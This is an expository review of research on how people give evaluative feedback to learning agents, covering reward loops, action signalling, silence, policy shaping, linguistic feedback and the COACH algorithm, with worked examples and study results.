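Teachers didn't adapt their rewards to suit the learner. In Experiment 3a, people gave reward maximizers about the same rewards for correct steps on the path as they gave action-signalling learners (p = 0.86), and gave model-based learners slightly more than model-free ones. In Experiment 3b, rewards again did not differ overall, but teachers gave reward maximizers larger rewards for the later steps on the path, which makes it more attractive to stay near the house without entering. In Experiment 3c, the learner's type made no detectable difference. Rewards shrank over the ten days at about the same rate for every type of learner.

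This analysis covers only the rewards for correct steps. A teacher could also have broken the loops by punishing more, but the learners kept failing, so if many people tried that, it wasn't enough.

The finding seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's maze experiment, where teachers gave far-sighted learners much more punishment relative to reward, but the two results are compatible if people judge each step by a fairly constant standard. A learner that keeps walking back and forth takes more wrong steps, so it gets more punishment even if its teacher's response to any given step hasn't changed. Ho and colleagues compared feedback for the same few steps across learners, which is the better way to test whether teachers change strategy.

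### What else could explain the loops?

The experiments are strong evidence that the feedback people ordinarily give is not a set of incentives that a reward maximizer could follow to the goal. It is less clear that this is because people intend to communicate.

People may fail to notice the loops. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake. The participants in Experiment 1a knew that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises, but they had to combine six separate steps, shown in random order, to notice that their own feedback offered the same trade. Experiment 3 partly addresses this objection because the teachers watched the loops happen. But a teacher who sees a dog wander back and forth may conclude that it's confused or stubborn, and if so, she will keep rewarding correct steps whether she thinks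 of the rewards as incentives or as messages.

Teachers may also have assumed that the learner has wants of its own. Ho and colleagues model the dog as caring only about feedback, but acknowledge that a real dog might dislike unnecessary walking. The six-step loop earned the dog +1.20 on average in Experiment 1a. An effort penalty of 0.2 per step, less than half the value of one "good dog", would cancel this out, so a person used to real dogs could reasonably expect the animal to go indoors after a while. That penalty would not solve the problem for the state trainers, whose dogs could earn a reward for every step on the path.

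Loops also don't distinguish a learner that interprets feedback from one that only looks one step ahead. The 2015 report points out that the two models choose the same actions when the discount factor is low enough. TAMER would therefore also have no trouble learning from these teachers, although it doesn't infer what they want. The participants' answers about scoldings and praises suggest that they didn't think of dogs as living entirely in the moment, which is some evidence against the one-step alternative.

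State training is the largest gap in the account, because it was as common as action signalling. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later, or that they expected the dog to recognize path and garden as two kinds of place. This feedback still fits the action-signalling model poorly. On the middle tile of the top row, a strict state trainer rewards both a step into the house and a step back the other way, so a learner that expects a single correct action gets conflicting evidence.

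Action values would produce a similar pattern. If reaching the house is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the step from that middle tile into the house has an action value of 1. The step back has a value of 0.81, because the house is still only two steps away afterwards. A teacher who reported these values would reward both steps. Action values also rise towards the goal, and in four of the five experiments with a continuing learner, people did give larger rewards for steps nearer the house, by about 0.06 to 0.08 per step on the path. This is only weak evidence for action values, since teachers who merely mark steps as right could also become more enthusiastic near the end. The loops are evidence against feedback as a reward to accumulate, and against literal optimal advantages, which are never positive and so can't add up to a positive total around a loop. But they are consistent with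 both marks for correctness and action values.

These results all come from one nine-tile map, which Ho and colleagues designed so that a reasonable signalling strategy would create a loop. The participants were online workers who knew that the dogs and the child weren't real, and the most they could lose was a bonus of less than a dollar, in Experiment 2a. Ho and colleagues also expect that people often mix the two uses of feedback. A treat can signal approval partly because it's pleasant, and hardly anyone would use a shock to mean "correct".

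### Why communicating might work better

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that using rewards as messages has several advantages. Like Knox and Stone, they start by noting that a teacher may already know where an action leads. The learner could therefore treat the teacher's approval as information about the action's value and adopt that value directly. Ho and colleagues call this value feedback, as opposed to reward feedback, which the learner tries to collect for its own sake.

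Reward feedback can teach a sequence of actions, but it takes a lot of work from the teacher, who has to punish steps in the wrong direction to prevent positive reward cycles. Longer tasks require more of these corrections.

The effects of value feedback also last longer. Consider a girl whose father praises her for sharing her toys. If she shares only to be praised, she has no reason to continue when he leaves the room. But if she took his praise to mean that sharing leads to something good, she learns nothing new from his silence, so she can carry on and may discover that sharing wins her friends. If no benefit ever appears, she may eventually stop. She may also come to enjoy sharing for itself. Ho and colleagues call this reward update, because it changes her basic reward and not just her estimate of what leads to it.

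A learner can draw wider conclusions from value feedback too. In another example from Ho and colleagues, a toddler climbs onto a chair to reach the kitchen counter and a shiny object on it. His mother knows the object is a butcher's knife and scolds him while he is still on the chair. If he takes the scolding as a comment on where his plan was leading, he can infer that he should also keep off the counter and away from the object, without being scolded for each. He needn't conclude anything about the refrigerator, which is equally close but isn't part of his plan. He can make this inference only if he considers what his mother was thinking. Ho and colleagues think this helps explain why animals rarely use rewards to teach one another, even though they learn readily from them.

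This argument is about what would work well, so it can't establish that people learn this way. Ho and colleagues rely mostly on studies of imitation, and they describe this evidence as circumstantial. In these studies, for example, children copy an action more faithfully when an adult signals that she is teaching. The argument also supports interpreting feedback as an action value, which reports how good an action is. The interpretation in the garden experiments was action signalling, in which feedback only marks the action as right or wrong. Durability and easy teaching are advantages of both.

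Some evidence comes from people who receive feedback. The 2019 paper describes earlier studies of a "praise/criticism paradox", in which learners who believed that the teacher already knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. This makes sense if learners ask why the teacher responded as she did, since someone who praises an easy success may not expect much, but not if praise is simply pleasant and criticism simply unpleasant.

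### Punishment without harm

Harmless punishment is a more direct test than loops because it has little or no value as an incentive. If people expect it to change behaviour, they must be relying on its message. In four experiments reported in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), people expected harmless but communicative punishments to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred them. They looked for the message in a punishment, and thought that someone would learn more from it when the intention behind it was easy to infer.

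These findings avoid the main weakness of the garden experiments, since participants can judge a single punishment without having to foresee a loop. However, the results on effectiveness show only what participants expect, and they could be wrong, for example by overestimating how much a harmless reprimand achieves.

People can also care about sending a message when they aren't trying to teach. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein found that people who would otherwise punish harshly accept a milder punishment if they can tell the offender why they are punishing. A wish to improve the offender's future behaviour didn't explain this. So a punishment can be communicative without clearly indicating what the learner should do next, and an action-signalling learner could misread it.

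The message may also depend on who is punishing. In the experiments of *What people learn from punishment* (2025), participants read about an authority in an imaginary society and rated how wrong an act was before and after seeing how the authority punished it. They also rated the authority's selfishness, bias and concern for justice, according to MIT's *Learning from punishment*. Their initial beliefs about the authority and the act affected how much their opinions changed. Similarly, a learner that treats every punishment as evidence of a wrong action assumes that the teacher is fair and well informed, and a learner that doubts this should draw weaker conclusions.

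### Teachers who keep track of the learner

The action-signalling model does not specify how teachers choose the strength of their feedback. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, studied this in a game similar to "hot or cold" with 243 online participants. The game had 64 objects, one for each combination of six two-valued features such as shape, colour and pattern. One object was worth 100 points and the others 1 point each. The teacher knew which object was worth 100 points and had to guide a partner to it by rating each of the partner's choices on a five-point scale from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (+2).

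The partner was in fact a script. Its first choice had nothing in common with the target, its second had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and colour. The fourth choice also had two correct features, but which two varied between partners. Some partners kept the correct shape and added the correct pattern. Others kept the colour, which they had got right only once, and added the pattern. The rest got the tone and pattern right but lost both shape and colour.

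Average ratings were −0.27 for partners who kept the shape, −0.93 for those who kept the colour and −1.32 for those who kept neither, although each of these choices was worth 1 point and had the same number of correct features. Teachers who reproduced the points or counted correct features would have rated them all alike. Ratings had also risen when the partner went from no correct features to one, although the number of points stayed the same. As with TAMER, people were therefore not passing on the task's reward.

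Rating the last group highest would have been most informative, because they had found two new features. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers prefer to build on what they and the learner have already established, even though this is less efficient. Their design also allows a simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge. Shape and colour may be easier to notice than tone, so teachers may have given those features more weight regardless of what the learner had done before.

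## Guidance, silence and words sent through a feedback channel

The action-signalling model treats every reward or punishment as a comment on the action the learner has just taken. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that many people don't give feedback this way, even when the instructions ask only for feedback. In their video game, Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated robot learns to bake a cake. It has to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot uses ordinary reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.75.

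Eighteen people trained the robot Sophie with a slider that sent a number from −1 to +1. The researchers told them that they could send feedback but could not tell the robot what to do. They could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The learning algorithm treated all rewards alike, so the researchers used the clicks only to learn what people were trying to say.

### Rewards for the next action

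If a reward is a comment on the last action, teachers who reward an object should usually click on the one the robot last used. Eight of the teachers did so for fewer than half of their object rewards. Thomaz and colleagues also looked at rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while the robot stood facing it. They argue that such a reward can only be a request to use the object, because the robot hasn't achieved anything with a bowl that is still empty and on the shelf. Fifteen of the 18 teachers gave rewards of this kind, and many said in interviews that they had tried to point out the object to use next.

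An ordinary learner credits these rewards to its last action, although the teacher means them to guide its next one. Suppose a learner in the corridor steps left from cell 3 to cell 2, and the teacher presses "good" to urge it to the right. The learner credits the step left, so it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

The experiment doesn't establish how often people do this with a plain button. Clicking on an object is a way of pointing, and pointing at something the robot hasn't touched looks like a request. Some teachers also said they didn't understand what the object rewards meant to the robot, and many stopped using them when they saw no effect. The clicks are good evidence that people want to guide a learner, but they only weakly support the claim that many ordinary button presses are about future actions.

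Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), gave teachers a way to guide a robot separately from rewarding it. Right-clicking an object drew the robot's attention to it without sending a reward. Untrained players who had this option taught the task in fewer actions and attempts, with fewer failures before the first success. In another version, the robot looked at the objects it might use before choosing one. Teachers then gave more guidance when the robot had more options, so they seem to have offered help where they thought it was needed.

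### Encouragement, and "no" as "go back"

Knox and Stone later reexamined the first kitchen experiment for its surplus of early praise. On average, 69.8% of a teacher's rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that teachers may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on punishment because the robot didn't visibly react to it.

Later studies changed the game to address each idea. In work published in 2008, Thomaz and Breazeal added a button just for motivation. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues) reports that people who had this button used the evaluation channel less for encouragement, and that the robot learned better. Some of the surplus praise in the original game was therefore probably encouragement, which the robot could not tell apart from approval of its last action.

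Thomaz made punishment visible by having the robot reverse its last action, if it could, after a reward below −0.25. For example, it would put down an object it had just picked up. The robot still learned from the punishment. She compared this version with the original in a test with 97 online players.

| Average per training session | Ordinary learner | Learner that reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 |
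| Failed attempts before first success | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Actions before first success | 209 | 165 |
| Different states visited | 48 | 42 |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the last (p = 0.095). They show that going back after a punishment is useful in this kitchen, but not that teachers meant "go back". A robot that retreats from a mistake will fail less often whatever the teacher had in mind. Thomaz also gave a physical robot, Leonardo, a different response. When Leonardo did a task wrongly and its teacher said so, it stayed where it was and waited for her to lead it through the missing steps. Thomaz concludes that a learner will probably need both responses, so a "no" alone doesn't determine what the learner should do next.

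### What silence means

Sophie's teachers sent about 0.77 rewards per action, so many actions got no response. TAMER learns nothing from silence, and a learner like Cobot counts it as a reward of zero. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) treats silence as evidence whose meaning depends on the teacher's habits.

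Their model has three parameters. The teacher misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$. If she thinks the action was correct, she stays silent with probability $\mu_+$ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability $\mu_-$ and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is therefore

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-$$

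$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

Suppose that the learner steps right from cell 3 and hears nothing. It started with a probability of 0.5 that right is correct, and the teacher misjudges one action in ten. If she mainly rewards, she might be silent about 10% of the actions she thinks correct and 90% of those she thinks wrong. The probability of silence is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if right is correct, and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the learner's belief that right is correct falls to

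$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.18}{0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.82} = 0.18$$

If she mainly punishes, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ swap values and the same silence raises the belief to 0.82. If she is equally likely to be silent in both cases, the belief stays at 0.5. An explicit reward would raise it to 0.9 with any of these teachers. Silence can be nearly as informative as an explicit reward here, but a learner that misjudges its teacher will update its belief in the wrong direction.

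Loftin and colleagues studied people's feedback habits by asking university students and amateur dog trainers to train an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The researchers classified teachers by whether they responded to more than half of the dog's correct moves and to more than half of its wrong ones.

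| Strategy | Correct moves | Wrong moves | Silence suggests | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | mostly reward | mostly silence | wrong | 125 |
| Balanced | mostly reward | mostly punishment | little | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | mostly silence | mostly punishment | correct | 6 |
| Inactive | mostly silence | mostly silence | little | 3 |

The counts probably refer to training sessions rather than people, because they add up to 227 and only 169 people took part in the two studies, many of whom trained more than one dog. Silence meant "wrong" in 55% of cases and "right" in fewer than 3%.

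The researchers' main algorithm searches for the policy that makes the feedback most probable, given assumed values for $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. In 53% of sessions in the first study, it learned the right move for all 12 places. Learners that treated feedback as a number did so in 17% of sessions if they ignored silence and 19% if they counted it as zero. The dog's moves had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so positive reward cycles can't explain this gap.

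A second algorithm infers the teacher's habits during training. Once explicit rewards have shown which move is right for one rat, the algorithm can check whether the teacher's silences there followed right or wrong moves. It then uses that to interpret her silences in situations where she has given little feedback. In the second study, whose participants were all dog trainers, it learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the first algorithm.

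Both algorithms assume that a teacher's habits stay the same throughout. Cobot's satisfied users suggest that these habits can change, since they stopped rewarding behaviour they liked. Their silence may have meant "wrong" early on and "fine, as usual" later.

### Approval as a noisy label

Griffith and colleagues introduced another way of treating feedback as evidence in 2013, under the name policy shaping. It takes each press as a label on an action, "good" or "bad", which is correct with probability $C$. Let $\Delta$ be the number of positive labels minus the number of negative ones for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is good is then

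$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.7$, one approval gives 0.7, three give 0.93 and three disapprovals give 0.07. An approval and a disapproval cancel out.

The learner also collects the task's own reward, from which it estimates action values and a probability for each action. It multiplies this probability by $P_c$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose early bad luck has left a learner in the corridor with a probability of only 0.2 of going right from cell 4. If the teacher has approved of right three times and disapproved of left three times, the products are 0.2 × 0.93 for right and 0.8 × 0.07 for left, and rescaling them gives right a probability of 0.76. The feedback changes which actions the learner tries but isn't added to the rewards, so a generous teacher can't create a positive reward cycle.

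Policy shaping evaluates each action separately, unlike Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner, so several actions can be good in the same state. This difference matters if teachers approve of more than one way to do a task.

Griffith and colleagues had tested the method only with a simulated teacher. In 2015, Cederborg and colleagues tried it with 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of the video game Pac-Man and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". A simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy labeled the same recordings. Over 1,000 games on the harder of two boards, learners scored an average of 354 without a teacher, 372 with the simulated teacher's labels and 413 with the volunteers' labels. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that the volunteers did better because they accepted several good strategies, whereas the simulated teacher marked any departure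 from its own strategy as bad.

The volunteers gave no response to 30% of the actions on average, and instructions about silence changed how useful their labels were. After the first round, the researchers told 13 of them that Pac-Man would treat silence as a sign that it had made no mistake, and told the other 13 that it would treat silence as a sign that it could have done better. On the harder board, learners scored 371 with labels from the first group, who could stay silent about good moves, and 410 with labels from the second, who could stay silent about poor ones. One likely reason is that Pac-Man often has several possible moves, so approving a good one narrows the choice more than ruling out a bad one.

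The keys stood for "correct" and "bad", so the volunteers had little choice but to label actions. Their success shows that people can supply good labels when asked and that a learner can use them. It is much weaker evidence that people given a button without an explanation would also use it to label actions.

### When teachers can use words

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let teachers write whatever they liked instead of limiting them to a button. 104 pairs of online participants played ten games each. In each game, one player had eight seconds to steer a robot around a field of coloured shapes and collect some of them. Only the other player, the teacher, could see how many points each shape was worth. The teacher then sent chat messages, and the next game began with a new arrangement of shapes.

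The researchers used a program trained on 685 hand-labelled examples to sort the messages into three forms. Evaluative messages, such as "Not a good move", judge what the learner did and appeared in 63% of games. Descriptive messages, such as "I think Yellow is bad", explain what is valuable and appeared in 34%. Imperative messages, such as "Top left would have been better", name a better choice and appeared in 6%. The figures total more than 100% because some teachers used several forms in one game.

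Teachers relied more on description at first and moved towards evaluation as their learners improved. In the sixth game, learners scored poorly and description became more common again. This suggests that teachers were responding to what learners seemed to need, and weren't simply getting tired of writing explanations. It also means that the share of praise in their messages depends on how competent the learner is.

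The low figure for imperatives is probably due more to the game's design than to what teachers wanted to say. Teachers could write only after the learner had finished, and the next field was different, so naming the best corner was of little use. In Sophie's Kitchen, the next action was moments away, and most teachers tried to influence it.

Sumers and colleagues also built programs that learn from such messages. A program gives each of the nine kinds of object an unknown weight $w$ for how much the teacher likes it, and each message a sentiment score $\zeta$. It then assumes that

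$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

where $f$ marks which objects the message is about. For praise, these are the objects the learner has just collected. If it collected two pink squares and a blue circle, praise with a score of 17 implies only that two thirds of the weight of pink squares plus one third of the weight of blue circles is about 17. The teacher may like both or only one of them. "Pink squares are good" applies to pink squares alone and settles the matter at once.

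One version of the program adds two rules about what teachers leave out. If a message names something without judging it, the program assumes approval, and it lowers the weights of any objects the message didn't mention. When trained only on descriptions, this version achieved 58% of the best possible score, compared with 41% without the rules. It achieved 50% when trained only on evaluations and 32% when trained only on imperatives. With live teachers, it averaged 43%, close to the 44% that human learners had reached. What teachers leave out is therefore informative even when they can use words, but the right inference differs from the one for an unpressed button.

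### What the teacher thinks the learner knows

Teachers who adapt to the learner need an accurate idea of what it knows. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (released in August 2026), Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) studied what happens when that idea goes out of date. Their 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. In each round, a participant built two arrangements and marked the better one. After every two rounds, a simulated second teacher taught the robot for two rounds behind a screen, so participants couldn't see what it learned in those rounds.

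Letting a teacher choose the examples helps because she knows the answer. A learner that picks its own two-way question gains at most one bit on average, enough to halve the possibilities. A teacher can choose a pair that rules out three quarters of them, which provides two bits. But her example adds nothing if another teacher has already ruled out those possibilities.

The robot could therefore also show a better and a worse arrangement to report what it had learned. In one condition, it summarized what it believed. In another, it estimated what the participant thought the robot knew and chose the statement that would best correct that impression. The robot's final beliefs were closer to the truth with these corrections than with no statements (a standardized difference of 0.30) or with plain summaries (0.24).

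Both effects are small, and the final beliefs also reflect the simulated teacher's work. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore measured how much the participants' own rounds reduced the reward the robot would lose through its mistakes. On this measure, corrections were better than no statements (0.24) but not detectably better than summaries (0.07, p = 0.48). The study supports telling teachers what a learner knows, but leaves it unclear whether the robot needs to reason about the teachers' beliefs to do so. It also makes silence harder to interpret, because a teacher may say nothing about a point she thinks the learner has already mastered.

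### Which action, which goal, or what next

When researchers call feedback an instruction, they may mean that it tells the learner which action is correct, what the goal is, or what to do next. Suppose a teacher punishes a learner for stepping left from cell 3 to cell 2. As a label on the action, the punishment means left is wrong in cell 3, but it doesn't tell the learner where to go from cell 2. As a statement about the goal, it suggests the goal is not to the left, so the learner should go right from every cell, including any it has never visited. As a request for the next step, it means "go back", which tells the learner what to do in cell 2 now but may not apply the next time it is there.

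In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) use "instruction" only for communicating which action to perform in a given situation, and "evaluative feedback" for communicating whether a performed action was correct. They also distinguish robots that only carry out an instruction from robots that learn from it. The first distinction fails when a teacher rewards the empty bowl, because the teacher is sending an instruction through a channel meant for evaluation.

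When people give feedback with a plain button, the evidence best supports reading it as a label on the action just taken. Learners that assumed this did well with the dog trainers and the Pac-Man volunteers, and many of Ho and colleagues' teachers gave feedback that fits this reading. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Loftin and colleagues compared their algorithms only with learners that treat feedback as a number. As with TAMER, the learners' success also doesn't rule out the possibility that the feedback encodes action values.

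Teachers also use feedback to request the next step. These requests are clearest when the teacher can point at something, and a separate channel for them is safer than guessing which button presses refer to future actions. Statements about the goal mostly need words. The closest equivalent with a button came from Ho and colleagues' state trainers, who rewarded any step onto the path and so seem to have been commenting on places more than on moves. A learner could interpret these rewards as a description, "the path is good", but it would first have to work out that the teacher was no longer judging its actions.

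## Feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour

Many teachers praise a correct action less late in training than at the start. Cobot's users stopped rewarding actions they liked, and teachers in Ho and colleagues' second experiment gave smaller rewards as the dog improved. A teacher who only labels actions should praise a correct step equally throughout, because it is correct however well the learner usually behaves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that the response to an action changes with how the learner has been behaving. They model feedback as the action's advantage over the learner's current policy.

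### Praise that fades

The advantage over the current policy is positive when an action improves on that policy, and it changes as the learner changes, whereas the optimal advantage is fixed and never above zero.

Suppose that the learner in the corridor can also step right slowly, which costs 2 points instead of 1, but has never done so. The advantages of its three actions in cell 3 depend on how it currently behaves:

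| Current behaviour | Step right | Slow step right | Step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time, otherwise left | +5 | +4 | −5 |
| Right 95% of the time, otherwise left | +0.11 | −0.89 | −2.11 |
| Always right | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The learner in the middle row needs an average of 1.11 steps to finish from cell 4 and 2.22 from cell 3, so a step right from cell 3 has an advantage of −1 − 1.11 + 2.22 = 0.11. Praise for that step shrinks almost to zero as the learner improves. A teacher praises the slow step when the learner wanders but punishes it when the learner walks well. The bottom row also gives the optimal advantages, which are the same for all three learners.

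Professional animal trainers deliberately adjust their feedback to the learner's current behaviour. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, they learn from behaviour analysis to praise a good action less as it becomes routine, to respond more strongly to larger changes, and to reward a rough attempt at first but punish it once the animal can do better.

### The same step after good and bad behaviour

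To find out whether untrained people do the same, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. "Bad" dogs walked straight over the green tiles, "alright" dogs took an unnecessarily long route around them, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. Participants saw examples of all three and learned which kind they had. They then rated each of the dog's steps on a slider from −50 to +50.

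Each participant watched three walks. The dog followed a script and ignored all feedback. Its first two walks were bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group, and its third was always alright. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of the third walk, which was the same step to the left in every group.

| First two walks | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
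|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog improved | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | p < 0.05 |
| Alright, so it stayed the same | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | p < 0.01 |
| Good, so it got worse | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | p < 0.05 |

The medians imply that at least half of the first group rewarded the step and at least half of each other group punished it. The paper doesn't report exact proportions or the number of participants. The evidence that the first group's ratings were above zero is weak, because it depends on a one-sided test (Z = 1.71). The evidence that this group differed from each of the others is stronger (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons).

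A fixed response to each step can't explain this result, but a true advantage doesn't fit it well either. In the steady group the dog did what it had done twice before, so the step's advantage was zero, yet people clearly punished the step. If ratings tracked advantage, the dog that got worse should have received the lowest ones, but its ratings didn't differ detectably from the steady dog's. This pattern would appear if teachers punished any detour except one that improved on the dog's past behaviour. The steady group had also watched the dog ignore their feedback for two walks, which may have made them harsher.

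### From a teacher's signal to a change in policy

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner for such feedback called COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It adjusts its policy directly, without first predicting the teacher's signal. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers and $\rho$ for its expected return from the start. A standard result called the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change $\theta$:

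$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the learner visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. The learner doesn't need to calculate the whole sum, because it samples the terms by acting. After each action it makes the update

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\, f$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ compensates for the fact that the learner tries some actions more often than others. If the signal $f$ equals the action value on average, the update follows the gradient on average.

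It still does so if we subtract any baseline $v(s)$ that doesn't depend on the action. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the baseline cancels:

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)\, v(s) = v(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The signal is the advantage when the baseline is $V^\pi(s)$. In the corridor, suppose the learner goes right from cell 3 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ it is equally likely to go right or left, and the fraction in the update is +0.5 after a step right and −0.5 after a step left. The advantages of +5 and −5 both change $\theta$ by $+2.5\alpha$, so praise for going right and punishment for going left have the same effect. Using the action values of −9 and −19 as the signal instead would produce changes of $-4.5\alpha$ and $+9.5\alpha$, which also average $+2.5\alpha$ but are much noisier.

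In an ordinary actor-critic program, the critic learns state values and uses them to estimate each action's advantage. COACH replaces the critic with a human teacher. If her signal equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. She would have to see inside the learner to give exact advantages, so in practice she estimates its policy by watching it. COACH treats silence as zero and leaves the policy unchanged, which is correct when the learner has behaved as usual.

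COACH works with any baseline, so a strict teacher and a lenient one change its policy in the same direction on average. We therefore can't infer from its success which baseline people use.

Teachers don't respond to every action, so COACH also keeps an eligibility trace $e$, a fading record of recent choices:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

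Feedback affects only the latest action when $\lambda = 0$, and a long sequence of actions when $\lambda$ is close to 1. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner's later advantages average zero regardless of what it has just done. If feedback gave the exact advantage at every step, the eligibility trace would therefore add only noise. The trace is useful when feedback is sparse or applies to a whole sequence.

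The drawback of a long trace is that it credits early actions with all the feedback that follows, as a reward maximizer would. Shah and colleagues propose a variant, E-COACH, whose trace never fades and which discounts later feedback instead. They prove that it converges when the feedback is a reward, an advantage, or a mark of 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. But the proof for marks sums over an endless series of correct steps, so it doesn't cover a task that ends at a goal. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, finishing from cell 4 earns marks worth 1, while pacing between cells 3 and 4 earns marks worth about 4.7.

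### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, run without an eligibility trace, with Q-learning, a standard reward maximizer, and a simplified version of TAMER. The task was set in a simulated grid of 8 by 5 cells. The goal, worth 5 points, was at the far end of the learner's starting row. Entering any of the six cells in between lost the learner a point, so it had to go around them to avoid the penalty. The simulated teachers gave the task's own rewards, marks for correct actions (with the goal and penalty points included), or the exact advantages of actions over the learner's current policy. The researchers ran each combination of learner and feedback type 99 times.

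| Feedback | Q-learning | Simplified TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Learned well | Could fail | Poor, but reasonable with a trace of λ = 0.9 |
| Marks for correct actions | Failed because of positive reward cycles | Best | Nearly as good |
| Advantage over current policy | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failed after 100 attempts | Poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

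Each learner did best with the signal it was designed for. COACH handled all three kinds, but only after the researchers changed its trace for task rewards. The advantage feedback came from a program that could read the learner's policy, so this comparison doesn't test how COACH does with a person's rough estimate. The update rule given for the simplified TAMER adds each signal to a running total, whereas the original TAMER corrects a prediction, so the simplified version's failures may not apply to the original. In a 10 by 10 grid, Shah and colleagues tested a version that does correct its predictions, and it also had difficulty with advantages. Q-learning handled all three kinds of feedback there, so its failures in the earlier comparison seem to depend on the details of the task and the feedback.

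### COACH on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. The trainer sent +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller, and COACH applied each signal to the robot's behaviour 0.2 seconds earlier. Actions before that point also received credit, which halved about every half second going back in time for +1 and −1, but only about every four minutes for +4. A single press of +4 could therefore reward everything the robot had recently done.

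The robot learned five behaviours with COACH in less than two minutes each, including following a ball and going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. With TAMER, it learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones.

The researchers then built a case where praise made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, it correctly stayed still. A single reward for staying still then made it move forward. The reward was lower than TAMER had predicted, so its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for moving forward. In COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action, so a teacher can reduce her praise without undoing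 what the robot has learned.

One of the paper's authors trained the robot, deliberately using the strategies that COACH supports. The tests show that those strategies can work on a real robot, but not that ordinary users would adopt them.

### Why might feedback decline?

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that tired or bored teachers would also give less feedback over time. But tiredness should make responses weaker or rarer, and it can't easily explain why people punished a step after some histories and rewarded the same step after others, all within three short walks.

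Teachers might also stop giving feedback because they think the learner is good enough. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues tested a version of this idea with students who watched a TAMER learner play Tetris. They told 27 students that the learner was learning from their feedback and 30 others that they were only critiquing a recording. If the idea were right, the first group should have given less feedback. The groups gave feedback equally often, and the data favoured no difference by more than four to one. However, the instructions told everyone to press a key after a good or bad move, which may have kept students from stopping.

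In a second experiment, some learners chose worse moves when feedback became rare. Overall, this had no detectable effect on how often people gave feedback, but it may have increased the amount given by those who trained their learner successfully (p < 0.1, with 10 people in one group and 16 in the other). Neither experiment helps much to explain a change of sign.

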